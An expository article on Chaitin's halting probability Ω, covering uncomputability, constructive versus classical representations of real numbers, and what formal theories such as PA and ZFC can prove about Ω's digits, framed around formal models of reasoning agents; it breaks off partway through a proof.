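# Representing uncomputable quantities in formal models of reasoning agents

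## The halting probability and what makes a number uncomputable

An uncomputable number is a real number that no computer program can calculate to arbitrary accuracy. Some uncomputable numbers still have exact definitions. The standard example is the halting probability, written Ω (omega), which is the probability that a fixed universal machine halts when fair coin flips choose its program. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin introduced it in 1975. It belongs to algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

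Uncomputable numbers appear in formal models of reasoning agents, which describe mathematically what an idealised reasoner observes, how it forms beliefs and, in some models, how it chooses actions. Some models contain uncomputable quantities in their definitions, while others describe computable reasoners that face questions no computation can settle. Ω is a good test case for both because its definition fits on one line and mathematicians know quite precisely how uncomputable it is.

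### Programs that halt and programs that do not

Here, a program is a finite string of 0s and 1s that contains all the data it needs. It either halts or runs forever. Many open problems in mathematics could be settled by knowing whether a particular program halts. Chaitin, in *How real are real numbers?*, gives the example of perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Nobody knows whether an odd perfect number exists. A program can check the odd numbers in order and halt at the first perfect one, so anyone who knew whether that program halts would know the answer.

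Running a program will eventually show that it halts, if it does, but can never show that it runs forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given program halts. Suppose a program H could take the text of any program and, after finitely many steps, correctly report whether it halts. Someone could then write a program D that obtains a copy of its own text (a standard programming trick allows this), passes it to H, and does the opposite of what H reports. If H reports that D halts, D loops forever; if H reports that D never halts, D stops. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such H exists. The difficulty arises only because there is no time limit. Whether a program halts within a year, for example, can be determined by running it for a year.

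A computable number is one for which a single program gives a rational approximation to any requested accuracy. The numbers π, e and 3/4 are computable, but most real numbers are not, as a covering argument shows. Each computable number has a program, and programs can be numbered, so the computable numbers can be listed. If we cover the first computable number between 0 and 1 with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, and so on, the intervals have total length ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, a point picked at random between 0 and 1 is computable with probability zero.

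That argument doesn't give a specific example of an uncomputable number, but Turing's result does. In a numbered list of all programs, the number's nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it does not. Chaitin points out that this number uses more digits than it needs. To find out which of a thousand programs halt, it is enough to know how many of them do, and that count takes about ten bits. One can run all thousand in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest never will. Ω applies the same method to all programs together.

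### The definition of Ω

The definition requires a machine whose programs form a prefix-free set, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. The end of a program can then be detected without an end marker. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set. By Kraft's inequality, if each string in a prefix-free set has the weight 2^(−length), the weights add up to at most 1. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrates this with the same four strings, whose weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The proof assigns to each string the interval of real numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with it. For example, the interval for 0 runs from 0 to 1/2, and the interval for 10 runs from 1/2 to 3/4. Two intervals can overlap only if one string begins the other, so the intervals for a prefix-free set do not overlap. Each interval's length equals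 its string's weight, and all the intervals lie between 0 and 1, so the weights add up to at most 1.

The machine must also be universal. For every other machine of the same type there is a constant c such that the universal machine can reproduce any of that machine's outputs from a program at most c bits longer. For a universal prefix-free machine U,

Ω = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p on which U halts,

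where |p| is the length of p in bits. Barmpalias (2017), in *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega*, describes the experiment behind the formula. Whenever U needs another bit of its program, someone flips a coin and feeds in the result. A particular program of length 10 comes up with probability 2^(−10), and Ω is the chance that the run ends.

Popular accounts, including Chaitin's own, sometimes describe drawing a program at random from a bag of all programs instead of flipping coins. In *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, Salehi (2023) objects that Ω is not the probability that a randomly chosen program halts under any infinite discrete measure, meaning any way of distributing probability among individual programs. This is a fair objection to the bag description, but it doesn't apply to coin flips, because there the probability is assigned to infinite sequences of flips, some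 of which never complete a halting program.

### A machine with four programs

A toy machine with only four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111, illustrates how knowledge of a halting probability accumulates. Program 0 halts at once, and program 110 halts at step 50. A mathematician inspects program 10 and proves that it never halts. Program 111 is still running, and nobody knows whether it will halt.

| Event | Lower bound | Upper bound |
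|---|---|---|
| Nothing has run yet | 0 | 1 |
| 0 halts | 0.5 | 1 |
| A proof shows that 10 never halts | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 110 halts at step 50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |

We can raise the lower bound just by running the programs, since it rises whenever one halts, but the upper bound falls only when someone proves that a program will never halt. After step 50, the halting probability is either 0.625 or 0.75, depending on whether program 111 halts. With only four programs, a clever observer may well be able to work this out. A universal machine has infinitely many programs, and by Turing's theorem no single method identifies all those that run forever. The lower bound still converges to Ω, but no computable rule gives its distance from Ω at each step.

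### Why the first n bits decide halting

Let Ω[n] be the number formed by the first n binary digits of Ω. (If Ω has two binary expansions, as 1/2 does with 0.1000… and 0.0111…, use the one with infinitely many 1s.) Then Ω[n] < Ω ≤ Ω[n] + 2^(−n). Given these n digits, the following procedure determines which programs of length up to n halt.

1. Run all programs in parallel, giving each more and more steps and bringing in new programs as the work proceeds. Whenever a program p halts, add 2^(−|p|) to a running total.
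2. The total climbs towards Ω, which is larger than Ω[n], so after finitely many steps it exceeds Ω[n]. Stop there.
3. Every program of length n or less that has not yet halted never will. If one did, it would add at least 2^(−n) to a total already above Ω[n], and Ω would be greater than Ω[n] + 2^(−n), which is impossible.

In the toy machine, for example, an observer who knew that the halting probability is exactly 0.625 could conclude at step 50 that 111 runs forever.

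Ω is uncomputable. If it were computable, some program could print as many of its digits as anyone wanted, and we could use those digits to decide whether any program halts on a universal machine, which Turing proved impossible.

The digits of Ω would be valuable in principle. Barmpalias reports a calculation showing that, for one particular universal machine, the first 7,780 bits contain the answer to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. But Calude, Dinneen and Shu note in *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* that the time needed to extract such answers from the first n bits grows faster than any computable function of n. They also warn that the theorem does not work in reverse. An observer who knows exactly which programs of up to n bits halt may still not know a single digit of Ω, because many longer programs can together change the early digits.

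### Random digits, and a different number for each machine

The digits of Ω are algorithmically random, which means that no program much shorter than n bits prints the first n of them. More exactly, every program that prints the first n digits has more than n − c bits, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n. To see why, suppose a program prints the first n digits. We can add instructions that use the procedure above to find every halting program of n bits or fewer, collect their outputs, and print the first string missing from the collection. No program of n bits or fewer prints that string, so the combined program must have more than n bits. The added instructions have a fixed length c, so the original program must have more than n − c bits.

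By contrast, according to *On the existence of a new family of Diophantine equations for Ω*, about log₂ n bits of advice are enough to recover n entries of the plain list of halting answers, using the counting trick described earlier. The list and Ω are both uncomputable, but only Ω is incompressible. No program that guesses Ω's digits one by one does better than chance in the long run, even when given all the earlier digits. The digits are still not matters of chance, since each has a definite value once the machine is fixed, but a sound formal theory can determine only finitely many of them.

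Ω is a family of numbers, one for each universal machine, and their values can differ widely. In *An Invitation to Algorithmic Information Theory*, Chaitin recalls that for one of his versions of the programming language LISP he could show that the first seven binary digits were all 1s, which puts that Ω above 127/128. Other machines have an Ω below 1/100. They all share two properties that seem to conflict. As Barmpalias explains, a number between 0 and 1 is the halting probability of some universal machine exactly when it is both algorithmically random and the limit of a computable, increasing sequence of rationals.

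### The first 64 bits of one halting probability

No program computes all the digits, but nothing forbids working out a few. Calude and colleagues did so for a small register machine, an idealised computer whose programs are lists of simple instructions in 7-bit characters. They generated every candidate program of up to 84 bits, ran each for at most 100 instructions, and proved that those still running at that point never halt. One program of 7 bits halts, one of 14 bits, three of 21 bits and eight of 28. By 84 bits the number had reached 2,559,837. They then had to limit the effect of everything longer. Because a longer program must extend one of the surviving beginnings, they could bound the combined weight of all programs of 91 bits or more: it comes to less than 2^(−68). Allowing for carries, that leaves 64 certain digits, which Calude and colleagues give as

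0000001000000100000110001000011010001111110010111011101000010000.

MathWorld records that the number begins 0.00787499 in decimal notation. Its binary digits, cut into blocks of seven, begin with the numerals for 1, 1, 3 and 8, the counts of halting programs for the four shortest lengths. The fifth block stands for 52, although only 50 programs of 35 bits halt. The extra 2 is carried over from the next length up, where 311 programs halt, because a block of seven digits can hold at most 127. Such carries stop anyone from reading digits of Ω directly off a list of short halting programs.

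The number may not deserve the name Ω. In 2009 John Tromp, a computer scientist, added a comment to Sloane's *Binary expansion of a Chaitin Omega number Omega_U* (2003), the entry for these digits in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. He objected that the machine is not universal, because each bit of data takes up a whole character and so adds seven bits to the program's length. The paper's own way of counting length confirms the seven-bit figure. Simulating another machine then multiplies the length of its data by seven, but the definition of universality allows only a constant addition. HaskellWiki's *Chaitin's construction* explains that a halting probability is provably random only if programs have access to raw binary data without overhead. The 64 digits remain correct digits of that machine's halting probability, and the proof that n bits decide halting still applies to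 it, but the objection puts its randomness in question.

In 2007, Calude and Dinneen returned to the problem with a more compact language in *Exact Approximations of Omega Numbers*. They obtained 43 digits for a version that reads its data four bits at a time and 40 for a version that reads single bits. The two results first differ at the 32nd digit, so even changing how one instruction reads its input produces a different Ω. Calude and Dinneen searched for looping programs partly by hand. To check how much that could matter, they assumed that in the four-bit version, 5 per cent of the programs they had classed as non-halting at the three greatest lengths actually halt, and the 43 digits stayed the same. Calude and colleagues had already called the approach "essentially non-scalable" in the earlier paper, because the loops become impossible to recognise by any uniform method.

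### Degrees of uncomputability

Ω is uncomputable, but a program can approximate it. Other numbers are harder to approximate, and three levels of difficulty are enough for most of what follows.

The computable numbers form the first level. The program for a computable number takes a requested accuracy and returns a fraction at least that close to the number. A number is approximable from below (technically, lower semicomputable) if it is the limit of a computable, increasing sequence of rationals, with no known bound on the remaining error. Ω is in this class. *Computability Theory*, a set of online notes, calls the input to the first kind of program a "precision parameter" and the input to the second a "patience parameter". Increasing the patience parameter gives a better approximation to Ω, but nobody can work out in advance how large it must be for a given accuracy. Constructive definitions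 of a real number depend on this distinction.

The third level drops the requirement that the guesses only rise. A number is limit computable if it is the limit of a computable sequence of guesses, which may go up or down and need not give any sign that they have settled. One example is 1 − Ω. Its natural approximations fall, and if some other computable sequence rose towards it, we could use the two together to compute Ω to any accuracy, which is impossible. Single digits of Ω can also change back and forth as the approximation improves. On the toy machine the running total goes from 0.100 in binary to 0.101, and then to 0.110 if program 111 ever halts, so the third digit changes from 0 to 1 and possibly back. Calude and colleagues point out that an observer of such an approximation cannot be sure of the kth digit until it has changed 2^k times, and that it may never change that many times.

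An oracle is an imagined device that answers a fixed class of questions, even if no program could. A halting oracle correctly answers whether any given program halts. A machine with this oracle can compute Ω. For any fraction q, one can write a program that adds up the weights of halting programs and stops once the total exceeds q. This program halts exactly when Ω is greater than q, so the oracle's answer shows whether Ω exceeds q. Repeatedly halving an interval that contains Ω then gives its value to any desired precision. The numbers a machine can compute with a halting oracle are exactly the limit computable numbers.

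Some questions cannot be answered even with a halting oracle. The arithmetical hierarchy sorts questions by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. Whether a program halts is a question of the simplest sort, since it asks only whether there is a step at which the program stops. Whether there are infinitely many perfect numbers has a more complex form, since it asks whether for every number there is a larger perfect one, and Chaitin notes that this is not a case of the halting problem. A halting oracle cannot answer all questions of this second form. Answering them all requires a stronger oracle, which decides whether machines equipped with a halting oracle halt, and the levels continue upwards without end.

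The Busy Beaver function expresses the same limit as a running time. In one version, its value at n is the longest running time of any n-bit program that halts. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson describes its "incomprehensibly rapid growth". It outgrows every computable function, because a computable bound on these running times would solve the halting problem: any program still running past the bound would never halt. *(FAPP) Infinity Does Macroscopic Irreversibility From Microscopic Reversibility* (2025) draws the parallel with Ω, whose digits take a similarly uncomputable time to settle.

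### Five questions for a formal model

A model of a reasoning agent can handle one aspect of a number such as Ω and fail at another, so it helps to consider each aspect separately.

1. Can the agent name the number? It needs an expression in its own language that picks out Ω and nothing else.
2. Can the agent approximate it? An ordinary program can approach Ω from below, but it cannot attach an error bound that shrinks to zero.
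3. Can the agent compare it with another number? If Ω is greater than 0.6, a program will eventually confirm this; if it is not, the same program may wait forever.
4. Can the agent hold a belief about it, for instance a probability that the thousandth digit is 1, and what would make one such probability better than another?
5. Can the agent test a claim about it, such as a seller's claim that a sealed box prints the digits of Ω?

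## Classical and constructive definitions of a real number, tested on Ω

How an agent specifies real numbers determines whether it can name a given number, approximate it or compare it with another. An agent cannot store all of a real number's infinitely many digits, so it stores a finite representation, such as a formula or a program. Different representations of the same number allow different operations.

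Mathematicians apply two standards to definitions of a real number. A classical definition succeeds if any standard proof shows that exactly one object satisfies it. A constructive definition must supply a method for producing or approximating the object. The two standards also interpret "or" and "there is" differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics*, a natural constructive reading of "P or Q" is that at least one of the two holds and we can decide which. Classical logic includes the law of excluded middle, which asserts "P or not P" for every statement P, even if nobody can decide which holds. A classical mathematician therefore accepts that Ω is either greater than 0.6 or not, while a constructive mathematician accepts this only given a way to decide which.

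Simpson (2000) notes in *Intuitionistic reals* that many descriptions of the real numbers agree in classical logic but define different notions in constructive logic.

### Five ways to specify a real number

The modern definitions of a real number come from two constructions of 1872. Georg Cantor built a real number from a Cauchy sequence, which is a sequence of rationals whose terms eventually stay within any chosen positive distance of each other. Richard Dedekind used a cut, which divides the rationals into those below the number and those above it. Five variants of these constructions matter for formal models of agents.

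1. A Cauchy sequence with a rate. The agent has a program for the terms and a second program, the rate (technically a modulus of convergence), which takes an accuracy ε and returns a stage after which no two terms differ by more than ε.
2. A Cauchy sequence without a rate. The agent has only the program for the terms. A suitable stage exists for every ε, but the agent has no means of finding it.
3. A yes/no cut. The agent has a function that takes any rational q and returns "yes" if q is less than the number and "no" if it is not.
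4. An open two-sided cut. The agent has one program that lists the rationals below the number and another that lists those above it. Every such rational turns up eventually. If the number is itself rational, it appears on neither list.
5. A lower cut. The agent has only the list of rationals below the number.

The table shows what each form allows when x is the number and q is any rational.

| Form | Approximate x to a requested accuracy | Confirm x > q when true | Confirm x < q when true | Always find out whether x > q |
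|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy sequence with a rate | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cauchy sequence without a rate | no | no | no | no |
| Yes/no cut | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Open two-sided cut | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Lower cut | no | yes | no | no |

With a rate, an agent can confirm that x exceeds q by requesting better approximations until one is above q by more than its possible error. If x equals q, the agent will keep requesting them forever. Without a rate, it can't confirm anything, because a sequence that has stayed near 0.6 for a million terms may still move to 0.9. Simpson reports that the widely accepted constructive definition of a Cauchy real therefore includes the rate. The PlanetMath encyclopedia entry *11.2.2 Dedekind reals are Cauchy complete* explains that "an approximation without an error estimate carries little useful information".

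An agent with a yes/no cut for x can approximate x by repeated halving. It tests the integers 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on until it has one on each side of x, then tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains x, and repeats.

Halving doesn't work for an open two-sided cut, because the midpoint might be x itself and never appear on either list. The agent can use thirds instead. Suppose x lies between q and r, and let s and t be the points one third and two thirds of the way from q to r. Since s is less than t, either s is below x or t is above x, or both. The agent runs the two lists in parallel until s appears on the lower one or t on the upper one, then discards the outer third this rules out. Each round leaves two thirds of the interval, so twelve rounds shrink it to less than a hundredth of its original length.

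### A number for every machine

A yes/no cut gives an agent more than a Cauchy sequence with a rate does, since it settles every comparison with a rational. Jessica Taylor, a researcher on the foundations of AI agents, showed that no single program can turn all such sequences into yes/no cuts. Her argument uses machines that return true or false if they halt, and gives each machine M a number f(M):

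- f(M) = 1/n if M halts at step n and returns true;
- f(M) = −1/n if M halts at step n and returns false;
- f(M) = 0 if M never halts.

For example, if M searches for an odd perfect number and returns true when it finds one, f(M) is positive if such a number exists and 0 otherwise.

1. One program produces a Cauchy sequence with a rate for every f(M). To find the ith term, it runs M for i steps. If M has halted by then, the program knows f(M) and uses it as the term. Otherwise the term is 0. As long as M is still running after i steps, f(M) is either 0 or closer to 0 than 1/i, so the terms from the ith onwards differ by less than 1/i. An agent that wants f(M) to within a thousandth only has to run M for a thousand steps.
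2. Suppose that another program could turn each of these sequences into a yes/no cut. Someone could then ask the cut for f(M) whether 0 is less than f(M). If M returns true, f(M) is positive and the answer is yes. If M returns false, f(M) is negative and the answer is no.
3. The two programs together would take any machine and return, after finitely many steps, an answer that matches the machine's output whenever it has one. Such a device is an arbitration oracle, and no program can be one, because a machine could request the answer about itself and return the opposite.

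A shorter proof works for cuts as defined above. Given any program P, let M run P and return true when P halts. Then f(M) is greater than 0 exactly when P halts, so the cut would solve the halting problem. Taylor's longer proof is slightly more general because it also works in Dedekind's original system, where a rational number could fall on either side of its own cut, so the function could return either answer when f(M) is 0. Her proof allows this because it never uses the answer for a machine that runs forever.

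### The correction about cuts

Taylor presented the result as a gap between Cauchy sequences and Dedekind cuts in constructive mathematics. Commenters objected that constructive mathematicians do not usually define a cut by a yes/no function. *Dedekind cut*, an entry in the collaborative mathematics wiki nLab, gives the open two-sided cut as its main definition. It rejects yes/no cuts for constructive purposes, partly because nobody can prove constructively that the sum of two yes/no cuts is also a yes/no cut.

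Taylor's numbers show how addition fails. Every f(M) is rational, so √2 + f(M) is irrational. An agent can compare √2 + f(M) with any rational q by improving its approximation until q lies clearly on one side, which always happens because the two are never equal. This gives a yes/no cut for √2 + f(M) by one method that works for every M, and −√2 has a yes/no cut because it is also irrational. Their sum is f(M), and no single method gives its yes/no cut for every M.

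The agent can list both sides of an open two-sided cut for f(M). If M is still running after i steps, the agent can put every rational below −1/i on the lower list and every rational above 1/i on the upper one. If M halts, the agent learns f(M) exactly and uses it to complete both lists. If M never halts, 0 appears on neither list, which the definition allows.

The same idea converts any Cauchy sequence with a rate into an open two-sided cut. Once the agent has an approximation a with error at most ε, it can list the rationals below a − ε and those above a + ε. The method of thirds converts a cut back into a Cauchy sequence with a rate. *Effectivizing Lusin's Theorem* (2019) includes a lemma that a machine can convert either form into the other for every real number.

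In constructive logic, converting cuts to sequences also requires an assumption. The definition guarantees that s is below x or t is above x, but both can be true, and the agent must pick one at every round to build a sequence. *Extensional constructive real analysis* (2018) calls a rule that makes these picks a "locator". A real number can have several locators, and it has at least one exactly when it has a Cauchy representation. The axiom of countable choice is enough for the conversion. Under this axiom, if each natural number has at least one suitable object, some function assigns a suitable object to each. PlanetMath's *11.4 Comparison of Cauchy and Dedekind reals* proves that the two kinds of real number coincide given either countable choice or excluded middle.

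An agent made of programs can choose by taking whichever item turns up first. PlanetMath's *11.3 Cauchy reals* notes that countable choice is valid in most computational models of constructive mathematics. So for such agents, an open cut and a Cauchy sequence with a rate are interchangeable, and Taylor's gap lies between these two forms and the yes/no cut. By contrast, nLab's *Cauchy real number* describes models by Robert Lubarsky in which countable choice fails and a Cauchy sequence need not have a rate.

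### One method for all machines, or one program for one number

Taylor's argument rules out a single method that works for every machine, but each individual f(M) has a computable yes/no cut. If f(M) is 0, a program that compares q with 0 gives the right answers, and if f(M) is 1/50, a program that compares q with 1/50 does. For the machine that searches for odd perfect numbers, one program of this kind is correct, though nobody knows which.

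The same is true of every computable number x. If x is irrational, better approximations eventually separate it from any rational q. If x is rational, some program contains the exact value of x and compares q with it. Either way a program for the yes/no cut exists, but this proof relies on excluded middle and gives no way to tell which case applies.

*Computability and analysis* (2012) traces how mathematicians discovered this distinction. In 1949 Ernst Specker compared Cauchy sequences, decimal expansions and yes/no cuts using only primitive recursive functions, a restricted class of computable functions, and found that they gave different collections of numbers. Robinson then noted that the differences disappear once all computable functions are allowed. Mostowski found that they reappear for computable sequences of real numbers. When one method must work for every term, more sequences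 have computable Cauchy approximations than computable decimal expansions, and more have computable decimal expansions than computable yes/no cuts.

According to *Computable analysis and notions of continuity in Coq* (2019), Turing's original definition of computation with real numbers relied on binary digits and was flawed. The problem appears with Taylor's numbers 1/2 + f(M)/4, which always lie between 1/4 and 3/4. The first binary digit is 1 if M returns true and 0 if M returns false, and it can be either if M never halts, because 1/2 has two binary expansions. A general method for finding that digit would be another arbitration oracle. In his correction, Turing switched to signed binary digits, which include −1, so a later digit can make up for an earlier one that was too high.

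An agent usually needs the general method, because it encounters numbers through descriptions that its designer did not foresee. For each number, some program would give the right answer, but this helps the agent little if it can't tell which program that is.

### Ω as a lower cut

No program can approximate Ω to every requested accuracy. This rules out computable versions of the Cauchy sequence with a rate, the yes/no cut and the open two-sided cut, because each would make such approximation possible. The lower cut and the Cauchy sequence without a rate are still available, and an agent can get both from the running total of the weights of halted programs. The successive totals form the sequence, and the agent can list a rational as a member of the lower cut as soon as the total exceeds it.

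Specialists have other names for numbers approximable from below. Calude, Coles and colleagues (1998), in *Degree-Theoretic Aspects of Computably Enumerable Reals*, call them computably enumerable reals. *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) defines, alongside the Cauchy representation, a "lower" representation in which the computable numbers are exactly those approximable from below. Constructive mathematicians call anything specified by a lower cut a lower real.

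The lower cut is much more useful than a sequence without a rate of convergence. Every rational on its list is a lower bound for Ω, whereas such a sequence gives no bound at any finite stage. An agent can always turn a lower cut into a sequence by recording the largest rational listed so far, but it can't always do the reverse. For example, 1 − Ω is the limit of a computable sequence, but no program can list the rationals below it.

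The phrase "Cauchy sequence without a rate" means different things in classical and constructive logic. Classically, the totals for Ω have a rate of convergence, because for each accuracy there is a least stage at which they have settled to within it, but no program computes this stage from the accuracy. Constructively, a proof that a suitable stage exists for each accuracy must supply the stage, and countable choice then collects these stages into a rate. Without some further principle, a constructive mathematician therefore cannot prove that the totals form a Cauchy sequence. Bauer (2006), in *Can someone give me an example of*, distinguishes "effectively" from "classically" Cauchy sequences. The totals for Ω are only classically Cauchy.

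Excluded middle also turns the lower cut into a two-sided one, whose upper half consists of every rational greater than all those in the lower half. For Ω this upper half is well defined, but no program can list it. If an agent instead adds whatever upper bounds it can prove, the result is what nLab calls an interval cut. In the toy machine with four programs, after step 50, the lower list contains everything below 0.625 and the upper list everything above 0.75. The rationals from 0.625 to 0.75 are on neither list. The method of thirds would stall there, because while program 111 is still running, 0.65 need never appear on the lower list, nor 0.70 on the upper one.

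The average of two lower reals is a lower real, but their difference may not be. An agent can approximate the average of two machines' halting probabilities from below by averaging the running totals. The difference between the totals rises when a program halts on one machine and falls when one halts on the other. It converges to a limit computable number, but in general it isn't guaranteed to be a lower or upper bound on that number.

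### Specker's sequences

By the monotone convergence theorem, every increasing sequence with an upper bound has a limit. According to *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (2016), Turing observed without proof in 1937 that the limit can be uncomputable even when the sequence is computable. Specker proved this in 1949. A Specker sequence is a computable, increasing, bounded sequence of rationals whose limit is uncomputable.

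One construction produces a sequence of decimals made of 3s and 4s. It numbers all programs and, at stage m, runs the first m of them for m steps each. The nth decimal place is 4 if the nth program has halted by then, and 3 if it hasn't. The sequence starts at 0.3333…. If the second program halts at step 5, the sequence rises to 0.3433… at stage 5, and if the first program halts at step 900, it rises again by at least 0.1. The terms never decrease and never exceed 0.4444….

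A computable rate of convergence for this sequence would solve the halting problem. To find out whether the nth program halts, an agent would use the rate to find a stage after which the terms rise by less than half a unit in the nth decimal place. A change in that place from 3 to 4 adds a whole unit, so no such change can come later. The agent would only have to read the digit. (If the stage is less than n, it should wait until stage n.)

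Skipping terms doesn't help either. Bauer notes that a computable subsequence with a computable rate of convergence would have a computable limit. But the original sequence is increasing, so any subsequence has the same limit as the whole, and that limit is uncomputable.

The running totals for Ω are another Specker sequence, according to nLab's *Specker sequence*. The entry also says that constructive mathematicians can use the sequence to work with such a number without assuming that the number exists as a real number.

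How damaging this is depends on the kind of constructive mathematics. In the Russian school, founded by Andrei Markov, every real number is computable, so Specker's example refutes the monotone convergence theorem. Bridges (2026), in *Monotone convergence theorems equivalent to Markov's principle*, describes a Specker sequence in this setting as one in [0, 1] that eventually stays a positive distance away from each point of the interval. The running totals for Ω illustrate this. For any computable number x, they either end up at least some fixed distance above x or always stay at least some fixed distance below it. Their limit would be Ω, which is not a real number in the Russian school. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Specker sequence* gives the traditional view, in which the limit exists and the example shows that a simple sequence can have a complicated limit.

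### The limited principle of omniscience

Errett Bishop, who developed a large part of analysis constructively, worked with neither the Russian assumption nor excluded middle. In his setting, mathematicians can measure how far a classical theorem goes beyond constructive proof by finding a logical principle equivalent to it. For monotone convergence the principle is the limited principle of omniscience, or LPO:

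For every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, either every term is 0 or some term is 1.

The limited principle of omniscience (LPO) is the principle that every binary sequence either contains a 1 or consists entirely of 0s. This is trivial in classical mathematics, but read constructively it requires a way to decide which alternative holds. For the sequence whose nth term is 1 if a given program has halted by step n and 0 otherwise, that means deciding whether the program halts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even classical mathematicians can prove LPO false if it is read as a claim about algorithms.

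L. E. J. Brouwer first raised objections of this kind, using particular unsolved problems. For n ≥ 2, let the nth term of a sequence be 0 if 2n is the sum of two primes and 1 otherwise. Applying LPO to this sequence would settle the Goldbach conjecture. Diener (2018), in *Constructive Reverse Mathematics*, notes that such examples stop working when someone solves the problem, as Andrew Wiles did with Fermat's last theorem. Later authors therefore argued from LPO itself, which concerns arbitrary sequences.

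Monotone convergence implies LPO. Given any sequence of 0s and 1s, replacing every term after the first 1 by 1 produces an increasing, bounded sequence. By the theorem this new sequence converges, so constructively one can find a stage from which no two terms differ by as much as 1/2. Since every term is 0 or 1, the terms from that stage on are all equal. If they are 0, the original sequence never contains a 1. If they are 1, the original sequence has a 1 at or before that stage.

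Conversely, LPO implies that every increasing, bounded sequence of rationals has a limit, much as a halting oracle makes it possible to compute Ω. For each rational q, LPO implies that either some term exceeds q or none does, so repeated halving of an interval finds the limit to any precision.

Diener lists other statements equivalent to LPO, including that every real number is less than, equal to or greater than 0, and that every real number is either rational or irrational. An agent that could settle either question for every real number it holds would have the power that LPO describes. *Constructive Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory and the limited principle of omniscience* (2013) describes LPO as the usual dividing line between constructive and non-constructive theories. LPO contradicts both Brouwer's mathematics and the Russian school's.

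Weaker principles don't give a rate of convergence for Ω. Markov's principle states that if the terms of a sequence of 0s and 1s cannot all be 0, then some term is 1. It allows a search with no time limit once failure has been ruled out. Bridges proves it equivalent to a weak form of monotone convergence: a decreasing sequence of nonnegative numbers converges to 0 if, for every ε > 0, it is impossible that infinitely many terms exceed ε. Classically, the gaps between Ω and its running totals decrease to 0, but an agent can't use this result to find a gap smaller than 0.01, because it would need Ω to measure the gaps.

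An agent can always find a weaker kind of stability. Suppose it wants a stage m such that the running total for Ω rises by less than 0.01 between stage m and stage 1000m. It can test one stretch after another, starting each where the last one ended. Each failure adds at least 0.01 to a total that never reaches 1, so at most 99 stretches can fail. Diener calls a sequence metastable if such a stage can be found for every accuracy and every rule for choosing the length of the stretch. The idea comes from Terence Tao's proposal for recovering the finite content of theorems. Metastability doesn't replace a rate of convergence, however, because an agent that has seen the total stay still for a very long time has no proof that it has settled. Diener shows that the step from "bounded and metastable" to "convergent" is again equivalent to LPO.

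### What each kind of definition offers

Classically, Ω is the same number however an agent specifies it, and it obeys ordinary algebra. An agent can write 1 − Ω, subtract one machine's halting probability from another's, and assume that Ω is either less than, equal to, or greater than any given fraction. The proof that the digits of Ω are random assumes that each digit has a definite value. An agent that reasons in classical arithmetic can follow that proof and state its conclusion, even though it can't compute the digits.

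Constructive definitions are better than classical notation at showing which operations the agent can carry out. Consider two halting probabilities, Ω₁ and Ω₂. An agent can approximate the larger value from below by taking the larger of the running totals at each stage. It has no general method for determining which probability is larger, which it would need to choose between two actions with these values. A classical mathematician may define the maximum by first asking which number is larger. The constructive treatment separates the two tasks, because the maximum is a lower real and the comparison has no general procedure.

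A designer who uses constructive definitions must state for each quantity whether the agent holds a lower bound, a two-sided approximation or an exact test, and must check that every operation preserves the form that the next one needs. Some familiar theorems, including monotone convergence, also require extra assumptions under these definitions.

The two approaches can be combined by defining Ω classically and then asking which representations a given agent can compute. The answer also depends on the agent's resources, and *Effectivizing Lusin's Theorem* allows for this by defining computability relative to a set S of natural numbers that the machine may consult. If S encodes the answers to all halting questions, the machine can compute Ω in all five forms, but it still cannot compute the halting probability of a universal machine that also consults S.

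## What a formal theory can prove about Ω

An agent that reasons by proof starts from fixed axioms and accepts a claim once it finds a proof. Such an agent can be an ordinary program. *Gödel's Theorem and Information* (Chaitin, 1982) describes the crudest version, the British Museum algorithm, which runs a proof checker on every possible proof in turn and prints the theorems.

Most results about Ω concern two sets of axioms, Peano arithmetic (PA) and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC). PA describes the natural numbers with 15 axioms about 0, 1, addition, multiplication and order, plus an induction axiom for every formula. ZFC is the usual foundation for mathematics, and it proves everything that PA proves.

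### Naming Ω inside a theory

PA has no variables for real numbers, so the agent has to describe Ω through the running total of the weights of halted programs. *A Version of Ω for which ZFC can not Predict a Single Bit* (Solovay, 1999) expresses "the ith digit of Ω is k" as the claim that for every stage m there is a later stage at which the ith digit of the total is k.

PA can prove that exactly one k satisfies this formula. The first i digits of the total, read as a whole number, never decrease and never reach 2^i, so they change fewer than 2^i times and then stay the same. ZFC can also prove that the totals have a unique least upper bound in the real numbers, but neither proof gives the value of any digit.

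Calude and Hay (2009) show in *Every Computably Enumerable Random Real Is Provably Computably Enumerable Random* that if PA can prove a machine universal, it can also prove that the machine's halting probability, Ω, is algorithmically random. The condition is needed because PA cannot prove every universal machine universal, and they construct one for which it fails. By contrast, Calude (2009) notes in *Simplicity via Provability for Universal Prefix-free Turing Machines* that ZFC can prove the randomness of only finitely many finite strings.

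### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem for Ω

Chaitin proved that a sound theory settles only finitely many digits of Ω. Solovay points out that the theory only has to be 1-consistent, meaning that every program it proves to halt really does halt. If PA can prove the machine universal, 1-consistency is enough to make the theory's claims about digits true. If such a claim were false, it would fail at some stage m. The theory would then prove that a search through the stages after m succeeds, when in fact that search runs forever.

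The proof of Chaitin's theorem uses the fact that, for some constant c, every program that prints the first n digits of Ω is longer than n − c bits. Let p be the shortest program that lists the theory's theorems, and suppose the theory settles at least |p| + d digits of Ω, where d is a whole number chosen below.

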